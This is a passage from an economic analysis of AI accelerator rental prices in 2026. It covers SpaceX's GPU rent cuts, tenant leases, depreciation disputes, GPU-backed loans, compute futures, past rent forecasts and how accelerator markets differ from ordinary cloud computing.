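- SpaceX offered the 50,000 H200s to new tenants at about $5 for delivery in early 2027.

Google's lease price of $11.46 falls within the new range, which supports the comparison with large tenants. Before the cut, small customers paid about a third more than Google.

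Ornn's index of completed rentals had already started to fall. The peak rents below are calculated from SpaceX资讯's percentage declines, and the last column uses Ornn's September prices.

| Chip | Peak | Rent at peak | Rent in late November | Fall from peak | Change since 7 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 8 November | $9.95 | $9.07 | 8.8% | +34% |
| H200 | 11 November | $7.77 | $6.53 | 16% | +43% |
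| B300 | Mid-October | $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% | – |

Despite the declines, B200s and H200s still cost far more than they did at the start of September. SpaceX's cuts probably did not start the decline, because the B300's rent had already been dropping for more than a month when news of the cuts came out, although SpaceX may have offered lower prices privately before then.

### The rent at stake in the H200 block

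If all 50,000 H200s are rented out around the clock, the yearly rent is:

| Rent per GPU-hour | Yearly rent |
|---|---|
| $6.53 (Ornn's price in late November) | $2.86 billion |
| $5.00 (SpaceX's offer) | $2.19 billion |
| $4.00 | $1.75 billion |

At $5.00 per GPU-hour, the block would bring in about $183 million a month, equal to 6% of what Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX each month from December. SpaceX could manage the loss of the tenant, but may have more trouble finding ordinary customers for 50,000 GPUs.

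The offer is 23% below Ornn's price, but the gap doesn't reliably show how far SpaceX expects rents to fall. Ornn's price is for rentals now, while SpaceX is offering a large block for delivery in several weeks or months, and large blocks often come at a discount. SpaceX may not be accepting less than before. Anthropic's $5.27 average in May included many Blackwell chips, which normally cost more, so it was probably paying less than that for the H200s. The two companies have since amended the leases, and the current rent for this block is not public.

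Five dollars is also a profitable rent, because it is about two and a half times the full cost of an H100, and an H200 should cost only a little more.

### Why a connected cluster is a different product

On 28 November Musk said that batches of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper to rent, while tightly connected clusters for training were getting more expensive, in some cases by a lot. SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026).

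Network speed is a good technical reason for the same GPUs to rent at different prices. When a company trains a large model, it divides the work among thousands of GPUs, which have to exchange results after every step before any can start the next. Suppose each step takes one second of computation. If the exchange takes 0.1 seconds on a fast network and 0.9 seconds on a slow one, a step takes 1.1 or 1.9 seconds in total. The same GPUs then do 73% more work per hour on the fast network, so a customer could pay up to 73% more per GPU-hour for it.

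Mixing chip types causes a similar loss. Live in the Future puts the GB200's training speed at about two and a half times the H100's. If engineers gave each chip an equal share of the work, the GB200s would be idle 60% of the time while the H100s finished. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but this makes the software more complicated.

Answering users' questions requires much less coordination. One server, or one rack for the largest models, can handle a request without waiting for other machines in the building, so scattered GPUs do nearly as well as connected ones. Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly for this kind of work, which may be why Colossus suited it better than it suited xAI.

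Live in the Future describes Colossus as a single system in which every chip can communicate with every other at full speed, and argues that its GPUs are therefore worth more than the market average. The problems Bloomberg reported cast doubt on this for the older site. The H200s are probably there, and if so, they may not work well as a training cluster despite their number. That would explain how SpaceX could offer 50,000 GPUs below the market price while Musk said large connected clusters were getting more expensive.

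In August, large tenants were already paying up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt for large-scale capacity they could use soon, according to SemiAnalysis. With 480,000 GPUs in a gigawatt, that is about $11.90 per GPU-hour, about four times its conservative rent of $3.00. SemiAnalysis argued that the laboratories could afford this because a gigawatt of GB300s could bring in more than $100 billion a year in sales of AI output.

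Musk's claim about SpaceX's average rent is weaker evidence. An average can rise while every price falls, if the landlord adds expensive chips and loses cheap ones:

| Invented example | H200s | Blackwell GPUs | Average rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100,000 at $5.00 | 100,000 at $12.00 | $8.50 |
| After | 50,000 at $4.50 | 200,000 at $11.00 | $9.70 |

SpaceX is adding Blackwell capacity for Anthropic and Google and may soon lose the rent on its H200s, so its average rent would probably rise even in a weak market.

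### What Anthropic plans to do

Accounts of Anthropic's plans conflict. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) gives the sequence of statements, citing the technology site Wccftech. Earlier in November, Anthropic executives told financial analysts that the SpaceX leases would not continue past the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be glad to have the capacity back. A few days later he said Anthropic had told SpaceX that it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more capacity. SemiAnalysis then reported that Anthropic would give up the H200s. Musk responded that Google also wanted to rent more and that he was unsure which of the two companies would take more.

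Some of this could be true at once, because Anthropic might return old chips and ask for new ones. But it could not both leave by mid-2027 and expand for years. Both companies also had investors to reassure. SpaceX depends on the rent, and Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public, had reason to show that it would soon have cheaper capacity.

Anthropic's accounts make its executives' version plausible. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic does not name the supplier, but SpaceX received $5.03 billion that quarter from its largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. Anthropic told investors that this capacity cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, and that it planned to replace short-term capacity as its own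 long-term capacity became available. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) concludes that the SpaceX leases are probably the first that Anthropic would drop.

Reports that Anthropic will not "renew" the H200s are also odd, because its published agreements run into 2029 unless cancelled. Either this block has its own shorter agreement, or Anthropic intends to give notice.

### A few tenants and a few landlords

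From December, Anthropic, Google and Reflection are due to pay SpaceX a total of about $4.2 billion a month, about three quarters of it from Anthropic. In the third quarter, before the full rent began, SpaceX's largest customer already provided 34.5% of the company's total revenue, which includes rockets and satellite internet.

Other landlords also rely heavily on a few tenants. Microsoft and Anthropic account for 85% of the $103 billion in contracts at Nscale, a neocloud, according to a headline in the Chinese financial outlet that carried 龙's article. Anthropic has more choice of suppliers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists its commitments as $111 billion to Google, which is itself a SpaceX tenant, $110 billion to Amazon, $31 billion to Microsoft and up to $86 billion to Nscale and Lambda.

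The effect of Anthropic's move on rents depends on where it goes. If it replaced the H200s with GPUs that other customers could have rented, the total left for everyone else would hardly change. If it moves into data centres that suppliers are building for it, other customers gain 50,000 GPUs. If those customers previously had 250,000 comparable GPUs available, and rents fall by roughly 2% for each successive 1% of extra supply, the additional GPUs would increase supply by 20% and lower rents by about 30%. In a market of 2.5 million GPUs, they would lower rents by only about 4%. The size of the open market, outside long contracts, is not public.

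### Glut, lost premium or old stock

SemiAnalysis saw signs of a "broader pricing cooldown", and some investors took the cuts as the start of a glut. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell 11% on the day of the note. Parekh points to new American rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which could send some of those chips to the United States. In June, JPMorgan estimated that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

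Demand also looked weaker for a time. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, found that its American customers' spending on AI output rose 42% in July, but only 1.5% over August and September combined and 1.65% in October. But in the week to 15 November, it was 12% higher than a month earlier. Ramp's figures leave out consumers and the computing that laboratories use for training.

Overcapacity was still a long way off. Even at $10 an hour, SpaceX was charging about four times the full hourly cost of a new Blackwell GPU, so rents could fall by more than half and owners would still make a good profit.

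The Blackwell cut looks more like the end of a premium for small customers. They had paid more than Google because they could not find GPUs elsewhere, and SpaceX cut their price to Google's level. SemiAnalysis did not think the market had peaked. It assumed a rent of about $12 for a GB300 in its model and still expected new Blackwell projects to earn a good return.

The H200 offer looks more like an effort to rent out older machines before newer ones arrive. SpaceX has a reason to do this because its leases are short and it plans to add about 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, much of it with newer chips. But this cannot explain the whole decline in rents, because the largest fall was for the B300, the newest chip in Ornn's figures.

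Rents over the following months should help to separate these explanations.

| Rent | If a glut is starting | If small customers' premium has gone | If landlords are clearing old stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Blackwell clusters | Keeps falling, well below $10 | Settles near the price for large tenants | Holds until newer chips are plentiful |
| Large Blackwell clusters on fixed terms | Falls | Holds or rises | Holds or rises |
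| The 50,000 H200s | Much less than $5, or no tenant | About $5 | About $5 or a little less |
| Newest chips compared with older ones | Both fall | Little change in the gap | Older chips fall further |

The rent for large Blackwell clusters on fixed terms is the most useful of these, because only a glut should lower it. Musk said such rents were rising, while the brokers who saw startups reselling capacity in early December said multi-year rents were falling. Both could be right if they were describing different customers. Google can give notice from January, and Anthropic's two agreements open in January and March. If either company stays but negotiates a lower rent, that will be stronger evidence of a glut than any price SpaceX offers to small customers.

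## Forecasts made by accountants, lenders, traders and researchers

Companies that own or finance accelerators have to forecast rents, if only implicitly. An owner has to decide over how many years to spread the cost of a machine, and a lender has to judge whether the machine will still earn enough in its fourth year to repay a loan.

### Useful lives and the depreciation dispute

When a company buys a server, it spreads the expense over the server's useful life, usually in equal yearly amounts, which accountants call straight-line depreciation. A $50,000 GPU adds $8,333 a year to expenses over six years, or $16,667 a year over three. The company pays the same cash either way, but assuming a longer life makes its current profit look higher.

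Most large cloud companies have lengthened these lives since 2022. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) covers the changes at the five largest, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) covers CoreWeave's, *How the GPU Became Collateral* (Data Gravity, 2026) covers Nebius's, and Arpu covers Scaleway's.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Year of change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Four years, then six | 2022 |
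| Alphabet (Google) | Four years, then six | 2023 |
| CoreWeave | Five years, then six | 2023 |
| Oracle | Five years, then six | 2024 |
| Amazon | Five years, then six, then five again for some equipment | 2024 and 2025 |
| Meta | Five years, then five and a half | 2025 |
| Nebius | Four years | – |
| Scaleway | Three years | – |

In early 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumed for its servers while Meta lengthened its own estimate, although both were buying similar hardware. Amazon attributed the change to the faster pace of AI development and expected the shorter life to lower its operating income by about $700 million that year.

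In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused cloud companies of stretching the useful lives of their equipment to inflate profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Jim Chanos, who also bets on falling share prices, had accused Meta of the same thing in July. According to Data Gravity, both think a chip's true economic life is two to three years. DSHR's Blog cites a calculation by The Economist that a three-year life would take $780 billion off the combined value of five large AI companies, and a two-year life $1.6 trillion. The calculation assumes that investors would keep paying the same multiple of reported profit, which is doubtful because they can already see how much cash the companies spend.

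The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI, replied with rental prices. It puts 2026 chip rents 9% to 143% above what straight-line depreciation over six years would imply. On this argument, a chip that earns more than the schedule implies is losing value more slowly than its owner's accounts assume.

The contract rents reported by SemiAnalysis allow a rough check. A one-year H100 contract cost about $2.98 an hour in the second half of 2023. If that rent had fallen to zero in a straight line over six years, it would have been $1.99 in October 2025 and $1.74 in April 2026. The actual rent in October 2025, when Burry was preparing his case, was $1.70, or 14% below the line. By April 2026 it was $2.40, or 38% above the line.

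### A chip's value under steady and falling rents

However, depreciation is meant to track a chip's value, and value depends on all the rent the chip has yet to earn. For a chip of age *t* that will work until age *N*:

value at age *t* = Σ<sub>*k*=1…*N*−*t*</sub> *R*<sub>*t*+*k*</sub> ÷ (1 + *r*)<sup>*k*</sup>

*R* is the year's rent after power and other running costs, and *r* is the return the owner requires. Suppose a chip costs $50,000, works for six years and earns $15,000 in its first year, and *r* is 10%. Those earnings equal a rent of roughly $2.25 an hour before power costs, at 80% utilisation. The table compares the chip's value if rents stay the same and if they fall by 25% a year.

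| Age of the chip | Value, steady rents | Value, rents falling 25% a year | Six-year book value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $65,300 | $38,600 | $50,000 |
| 2 years | $47,500 | $18,900 | $33,300 |
| 3 years | $37,300 | $12,300 | $25,000 |
| 4 years | $26,000 | $7,300 | $16,700 |

Depreciating the chip over six years is too cautious if its rental price holds steady. If the rental price falls, the chip was a bad purchase from the start, and after three years it is worth half its book value.

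If rents fall as in the third column for three years, jump back to $15,000 in the fourth, and then return to their earlier path, the chip is worth $20,200 at the start of the fourth year. That is much more than $12,300 but still below its book value, because most of a three-year-old chip's value comes from what it will earn over several more years. One good year therefore settles the dispute only if it changes what people should expect of later years.

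A rent above the straight line also doesn't guarantee that a chip is worth more than its book value. If rents fell to zero in a straight line over six years, a three-year-old chip would rent for half of its first rent but have only a quarter of its lifetime rent left to earn. A chip at the low end of a16z's range could therefore be worth less than its book value, though one at the high end almost certainly is not.

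Customers were still renting old chips in 2026, which counts against critics of long depreciation lives. Six-year-old A100s earned more in September than in March, so a life of two or three years was clearly too short for them, although this was during a shortage. Chips can also break down. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, cites a failure rate of about 9% a year, at which only 57% of chips would last six years without repair or replacement. The contracts that neoclouds signed in 2023 and 2024 will provide better evidence as they expire, because the owners will then have to find customers for three- and four-year-old chips at the going rate.

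### Lending against GPUs

CoreWeave made GPU-backed lending a large business in August 2023, when it borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100s. It put the chips and its customers' contracts into a separate company, so lenders would have first claim on both if CoreWeave failed. The loan covered about 70% of the hardware's cost, at a reported interest rate of 11% to 14%. Other neoclouds copied the arrangement. Kruppa's *Chip-Backed Borrowing Boom Propels AI Computing Startups* puts the total borrowed this way at more than $20 billion.

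The advance rate is the share of the hardware's value that a lender will lend. It amounts to a forecast of how low rents could go before the borrower misses a payment. Suppose a lender finances a $50,000 GPU at 9% interest over four and a half years, a tenant pays for every hour, and power costs 11 cents an hour.

| Advance rate | Loan | Rent that just covers the payments | Rent that covers them 1.3 times |
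|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $25,000 | $0.88 | $1.12 |
| 70% | $35,000 | $1.19 | $1.52 |
| 80% | $40,000 | $1.35 | $1.72 |

According to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), lenders usually want a project's cash flow to be at least 1.3 times its loan payments, which leads to loans of 70% to 80% of value. In this example, cash flow with an 80% loan is just under 1.3 times the payments at the October 2025 rent of $1.70. At the rent of $2.35 five months later, it is well above that level, provided the rent lasts.

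Most lenders preferred to lend against a long contract with a reliable tenant, and they charged less interest when they could. Cape Fear Advisors report that CoreWeave pays an effective 7% on a loan secured by its contract with Meta, and 9% to 11% on newer loans that depend on its own guarantee. Small neoclouds without such a contract pay 8 or 9 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, according to Data Gravity.

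The loans are also shorter than the useful lives in the accounts. CoreWeave repays its recent guaranteed loans in about four and a half years but depreciates its equipment over six. A lender on these terms makes no forecast of what a chip will earn in the last 18 months of that period. Data Gravity searched one of the loan agreements for terms such as "appraisal", "residual value" and "liquidation" and found none of them.

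There is little evidence of what used chips sell for. The broadest public record of sales covers three years and 10,911 machines or chips, worth $26.3 million in total. Data Gravity gives rough estimates that a cluster two to three years old might fetch 50% to 70% of its original price if it is still running, and 30% to 50% if the lender has to dismantle it and sell the parts. A cluster depreciated evenly over six years has a book value of 50% of its original price after three years, which is where the two ranges meet.

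A lender could instead keep a cluster and rent it out. In 2025 xAI's lenders got the right to take over Colossus and rent it out until the loan was repaid. McNulty doubts that lenders would want to do this, because a cluster's output depends heavily on the engineers who run it, and those engineers might leave. Renting out the cluster would also expose the lender to falling rents, the risk it had tried to avoid.

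### Did lenders cut their advance rates?

Loan terms disclosed by borrowers do not support the claim that in 2026 lenders cut the share of the hardware's value that they lend from 80% to 50% while rents were rising. CoreWeave's August loan covered 70% of the cost of its GPUs, the same share as its first loan three years earlier. In December, SpaceX signed a lease worth up to $51.3 billion under which a financing company pays 85% of the cost of new GPUs, and SpaceX repays it over 4.75 years at about 8.3%.

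Both companies are unusual borrowers, though, and credit may have tightened for others. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, who wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely stopped lending to companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centres. Musk had reason to exaggerate, because SpaceX, his company, competes with them for tenants.

If some lenders did cut their advance rates to 50%, they may have expected rents to return to their earlier level rather than collapse. Suppose a shortage raises the market value of a GPU from $50,000 to $80,000. A loan of 50% of the new value is $40,000, the same as a loan of 80% of the old value, so the lender has ignored the increase.

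Interest rates matter less than rents. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* links new doubts about GPU loans to a recent Federal Reserve rate increase. In the example with an 80% loan, one more percentage point of interest adds less than 3 cents an hour to costs, while the hourly rent on a one-year H100 contract rose 65 cents between October 2025 and March 2026. A research note summarised in 中财网's *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026) also found that higher rates had little effect on existing projects, although they made refinancing harder. According to the note, a 15% fall in rents would undermine the returns on short rentals. That threshold must be based on rents much closer to full cost than those SpaceX was charging in November.

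### Nvidia's guarantee

In 2026 Nvidia began to offer neoclouds a guaranteed minimum rent, typically for six years. If a neocloud can't find tenants at that price or higher, Nvidia rents the GPUs itself. In return, Nvidia takes a share of any rent above the minimum. Nishball and colleagues give an example near the low end of the range, in which the guarantee is $3.68 an hour in the first year and averages $2.36 over all six. Those figures imply that the minimum falls by about 18% a year, if it falls at a steady rate.

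Suppose the neocloud rents a GB300 for $6.75 in the first year and Nvidia's share is 40%. Nvidia gets $1.23 of the $3.07 above the guaranteed minimum, and the neocloud keeps $5.52. If rents drop to that minimum, the neocloud breaks even or makes a small loss, but it can still repay its loan.

These minimum prices are as close as any large company has come to publishing a worst-case forecast for rents. But Nvidia has an interest in making them look safe, because the guarantee helps it sell chips. It has been more careful about resale values, and excluded its own chips when it guaranteed up to $105 billion of the value of data centres for OpenAI in August.

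### Futures on GPU rents

A futures contract lets two parties fix a price today for a later month. CME's planned contracts would follow Silicon Data's rental indexes for the H100 and B200, and each would cover one month's rent, according to CME's August announcement. At the end of the month, one side would pay the other the difference between the agreed price and the index, without delivering any GPUs.

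Suppose an AI company will need 1,000 H100s next March and buys 1,000 contracts at $3.00 an hour. If the index averages $3.60 in March, the company receives 60 cents for each of 730,000 GPU-hours, or $438,000, which makes up for the higher rent. If the index averages $2.40, the company pays $438,000 but saves about the same on rent. A neocloud could sell the contracts to protect itself against a fall in rental prices.

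How well the company is protected depends on how closely the index tracks the rent it pays. If its provider charges 90 cents more in March while the index rises by 60 cents, the company has to cover the other 30 cents. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) points out that rents differ by chip, location and contract terms. A rental future also does not fix the price a lender could get for a used server.

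杨 notes in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that nobody can store an unused GPU-hour. This makes compute futures more interesting to a forecaster than oil futures. If oil for delivery next year costs much more than oil today, traders can buy it now, store it and sell it later, which pulls the two prices together. They can't do this with GPU-hours, so the price of next year's H100 rental can move away from today's. It depends on what traders expect plus whatever they charge for bearing the risk.

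No large exchange had produced such a price by the end of October 2026. CME had hoped to launch its futures on 5 October, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator, extended its review to 9 November because the contracts raised "novel or complex issues". The CFTC had also asked the public whether GPU-hours were standardised enough to support futures. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported on 29 October that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses and that exchanges were still preparing to launch. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that Kalshi, an exchange best known for bets on events, was already offering a similar product in August. CME's chief executive complained that his contract faced a much longer review.

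Silicon Data publishes prices for up to 36 months ahead, but these are the company's estimates, and without active trading nobody loses money if they are wrong. BCG calculates that a reliable forward price would save data-centre companies $116 billion in interest between 2026 and 2030, because lenders would no longer have to guess future prices. This assumes $3.6 trillion of investment and that lenders would trust the new prices enough to lend at much lower rates.

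### The forward price in long contracts

The prices of contracts of different lengths imply a forecast of future rents. In July 2026, according to figures in Nishball and colleagues, a GB300 rented for about $6.75 an hour for one year and about $4.00 an hour at a fixed price for six. At the six-year price, renting for one hour in each year costs $24.00 in total. Subtracting $6.75 for the first year leaves $17.25, or $3.45 for each of the other five. Providers were thus willing to accept about half of the first year's rent for the later years. A steady decline of 22% a year from $6.75 gives about the same total.

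Landlords probably expected a slightly smaller fall than this, because they will take a lower rent in exchange for certainty. Either way, landlords and renters did not treat the shortage as permanent, even while rents were rising quickly. Short rentals of the similar B300 were still at $10.87 in late November, so the decline had not begun on schedule, but only a few months of the six-year forecast have passed.

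### Three published predictions

In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argued in *AI's $600B Question* that GPU computing was turning into a commodity. He wrote that new companies kept entering the GPU cloud business, whereas a railway between two cities has few competitors. He argued that in industries with high fixed costs and low running costs, such competition almost always pushes prices down to marginal cost, as it does for airlines. He also thought investors were overestimating what an H100 would be worth in three or four years.

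By 2025 many people in the market expected H100 rents to fall considerably as Blackwell chips arrived. Nvidia's Jensen Huang joked in March that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", though Nvidia had an interest in persuading customers to buy the newer chips.

In April 2026 SemiAnalysis predicted that rents for AI compute were more likely to keep rising than to fall. It expected AI laboratories to keep taking up new capacity, and thought rents could rise much further before they discouraged customers.

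| Prediction | Index used for scoring | Rent at the time | Rent later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, June 2024: down to marginal cost | One-year H100 contract | $2.35 | $1.70 in October 2025, $2.40 in April 2026 |
| Common view, first half of 2025: considerably lower | One-year H100 contract | $1.95 | $1.70 in October 2025, $2.40 in April 2026 |
| SemiAnalysis, April 2026: higher | Ornn's B200 index | $4.95 | $9.95 on 8 November, $9.07 in late November |

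Cahn was right about the direction of rents for 16 months. But the rent for an H100 never came near its marginal cost, which is little more than the 11 cents an hour spent on electricity, and by March 2026 it was back at $2.35. Neoclouds undercut each other, as he had described, until contract rents were close to full cost. Rents fell no further because demand recovered before owners became desperate. His claim about the value of an H100 after three or four years cannot be checked until 2027 or 2028.

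His hardware forecast was more accurate. He expected Nvidia's next chip to offer 2.5 times the performance at a 25% higher price, or twice the performance per dollar. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB200 offers 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the GB300 offers 2.33 times.

The common view in 2025, that H100 rents would keep falling, was proved wrong more quickly. Rents fell another 13% by October, then rose by 41% as Blackwell chips took over most of the market. People who held this view were right that a B200 would do far more work per dollar than an H100, but they wrongly assumed that customers would be able to get B200s.

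SemiAnalysis has the best record of the three, but over the shortest period. The B200's rent doubled in the six months after SemiAnalysis made its prediction, then started to slip. Its more precise forecast, that one-year H100 rents would rise by 15% to 20% in March, was slightly too high. The midpoint of its own survey rose by 13%.

A forecast of no change made in June 2024 would have been 38% too high in October 2025 and almost exactly right the following spring, so which forecast looks best depends heavily on the scoring date. None of these predictions gave a date for a turn in the market, though the turns would have mattered most to someone signing a three-year contract.

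### Compute prices in forecasts of AI

Researchers who forecast when AI will reach a certain level of ability also need to assume a price for computation. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it might take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and then when a developer could afford it. Cotra's central assumption was that computation per dollar doubles every two and a half years and eventually levels off. Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached about 1% of a large country's output. The median estimate for when such an AI would become affordable to train was around 2050.

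The effect of the price assumption can be worked out from the doubling times. If a project needs *K* times as much effective computation as a developer can afford today, the wait in years is

wait = log<sub>2</sub> *K* ÷ (1/*T*<sub>price</sub> + 1/*T*<sub>algorithms</sub> + 1/*T*<sub>spending</sub>)

where each *T* is a doubling time in years. The next table uses an invented target of one million times as much, with algorithms doubling every 2.5 years.

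| Assumption | Wait in years |
|---|---|
| Price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, spending every 2 years | 15.3 |
| Price-performance grows by 49% a year instead | 13.5 |
| Price-performance never improves | 22.1 |
| Computation costs three times as much from now on, then improves as in the first row | 16.6 |
| Spending doubles every 8 months instead | 8.7 |

Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year for 2023 to 2025 is well above Cotra's rate, but using it brings the date forward by less than two years. A permanent tripling of prices, about as much as the B200's rental price rose in the six months to September 2026, pushes the date back by just over a year. The delay grows to two years once spending has reached its limit, because only cheaper chips and better algorithms can then make up the difference.

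Spending matters more than the price trend. Buyers spent 16 times as much on accelerators in the last quarter of 2025 as in the first quarter of 2023, so spending doubled about every eight months. Cotra's assumption was about spending on a single training run, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but its error is much larger than any in the price trend. Spending cannot grow at that pace for nine years, so the last row of the table is best read as a measure of sensitivity.

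Later models treat prices differently. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI could take off makes hardware progress depend on research spending, so computation gets cheaper faster once AI does some of the research. The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, mostly counts chips instead of dollars. It projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, somewhat less than the factor of 2.6 that Epoch AI later measured. In such a forecast, higher rental prices change who gets the existing chips, but they affect the predicted date of advanced AI only if they lead companies to build more chips.

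## How accelerator markets differ from ordinary cloud computing

Amazon's posted prices for ordinary computing go back to 2009. The usable record of accelerator rents covers little more than three years, with one long fall and one sharp rise. Ordinary cloud prices can help fill that gap only where the two markets are similar, so the table compares them. The figure for OpenAI and Anthropic comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

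| | Ordinary cloud computing | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers | Intel, AMD and the clouds' own designs, such as Graviton | Five designers supply most capacity, and Nvidia received 79% of spending in 2025 |
| Time to add capacity | Months for servers in normal times, up to a year in 2026 | 36 to 52 weeks for chips in 2026, often years for a large grid connection |
| Growth of demand | AWS usage grew by about 90% in the year to mid-2014 | Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and rents still rose |
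| Concentration of demand | Spread over a great many businesses | OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025 |
| Contract length | By the hour, with optional commitments of one or three years | Most spending is under contracts, some as long as five years |
| How easily one machine replaces another | Easily, unless the customer has to rewrite software or move a lot of data | Easily for small jobs, poorly for large training runs or between Nvidia's chips and others |
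| Speed of improvement | The cost of a given job fell by 7–10% a year from 2015 to 2025 | The cost of peak computation fell by about 33% a year from 2023 to 2025, mostly in one jump |

### Which differences raise rents and which lower them

Slow growth in capacity and fast growth in demand both push accelerator rents up. When demand for ordinary servers jumps, a provider can usually install more within months. A neocloud in the same position in 2026 had to wait most of a year for chips, and its customers bid against each other in the meantime.

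The small number of chip designers also raises rental prices, but less directly. Ordinary cloud computing has several chip suppliers and three dominant cloud providers, while the accelerator market has one designer selling to dozens of providers. Wiesbach and Vickery (2026), in *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute*, argue that Nvidia encouraged this by giving neoclouds early access to its H100s. A few large buyers, some developing their own chips, could have bargained Nvidia's prices down. Nvidia's margin therefore keeps the full cost of a machine high, while competition among providers keeps rental prices near that cost whenever machines are plentiful. That competition could weaken, since the five largest hyperscalers have been increasing their share of the world's capacity.

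Rapid improvement in hardware pushes rents down. Newer machines reduce the rent on ordinary servers by 7% to 10% a year, and they can reduce the rent on accelerators by several times as much once customers can get the new chips.

The other differences can move rents either way. Long contracts leave only a small part of the market to absorb changes in demand. Suppose all 100 units of capacity are rented, 80 of them at fixed rents, and customers then want 5 more. If every rent could change, and each 1% increase reduced usage by 0.5%, rents would need to rise by about 10%. If only the other 20 units can be repriced, their rent has to rise by 56%. If demand instead fell by 5 units, their rent would fall by 44%. Subletting softens this effect, because customers with fixed rents can sublet capacity when the going rate is high. But the open market may be very small, since BCG reports that customers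 had committed to about 92% of new data-centre capacity before construction.

Concentrated demand has a similar effect, because one laboratory's decision can turn a shortage into a surplus. The difficulty of substituting one machine for another does too. BCG compares computing with electricity, whose price varies by location because power lines have limited capacity. A customer whose data must stay in Frankfurt cannot use a GPU in Virginia, so rents can rise in one place while machines sit idle in another.

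### What carries over from ordinary cloud prices

High fixed costs carry over almost unchanged, so a surplus can push prices well below full cost in either market.

List prices in both markets also move in steps, so a flat list price is poor evidence that supply and demand are in balance. The eventual correction can be large, as when Amazon cut its compute prices in 2014 and its H100 prices in 2025.

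In both markets, the large price cuts followed the arrival of challengers, Google in ordinary cloud computing in 2014 and the neoclouds in accelerators a decade later. The entry of a large new provider probably predicts lower prices better than the trend in hardware costs does, but it doesn't show when prices will fall. After SpaceX began renting out accelerators in May 2026, rents rose for months before it cut them.

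The 7% to 10% annual fall in ordinary cloud prices would have been a poor guide to accelerator prices. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell 43% over about two years, then rose 38% in the following five months.

### Why rents might follow ordinary cloud prices down

In November 2026, GPU rental providers were charging about four times the full cost of a new Blackwell GPU. Such high rents give anyone who can get chips and power a reason to build, and each new cluster adds to the competition. Wiesbach and Vickery regard renting out bare GPUs as a commodity business, in which providers without distinctive software have to compete on price. They also describe contracts long enough to repay the cost of the hardware. When such a contract ends, the owner can undercut anyone who has just bought a machine. The neoclouds' largest customers are also developing their own chips.

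If the B200's rent fell from $9.07 an hour back to its full cost of about $2.53, it would drop by 72%. Newer chips would lower the ceiling on its rent further. If the full cost per unit of computation kept falling by 33% a year, a chip bought in late 2028 could do an hour of a B200's work for about $1.14. That figure is probably too low, because buildings and electricity don't get cheaper as quickly as chips improve.

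Better software could also reduce how much hardware customers need. *Jevons or DWDM?*, a post on the blog divergentcompute, compares AI with optical fibre around 2000, when telephone companies had laid cables for a boom in internet traffic. New equipment then allowed each fibre to carry many signals at once, and capacity grew faster than demand, even though demand was rising quickly. The post accepts that AI software is getting much more efficient, but argues that the industry has assumed, without measuring it, that customers will use enough extra AI to offset the efficiency gains.

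The effect of more efficient software on total computation depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose better software cuts the computation per task to a third in a year, roughly the rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, and the price of a task falls with it. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers run 1.7 times as many tasks, but total computation falls by 42%. At an elasticity of 1.2, they run 3.7 times as many, and total computation rises by 25%. Economists call such a rise the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

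### Why they might not

If demand for AI is that elastic, efficiency gains make accelerators scarcer. Flight (2026) sees early signs of this in *Elastic Expectations*, a note for the trading firm Citadel Securities. The price of AI output fell by 40% between the end of June and mid-August, while AI spending per employee rose in July by 49% among the heaviest-spending 1% of companies and by 9% at the median company. If both changes covered the same period, usage among the heaviest spenders would have grown about 2.5-fold. An elasticity of 1.8 would explain that growth, and an elasticity of 1.2 would explain the growth at the median company.

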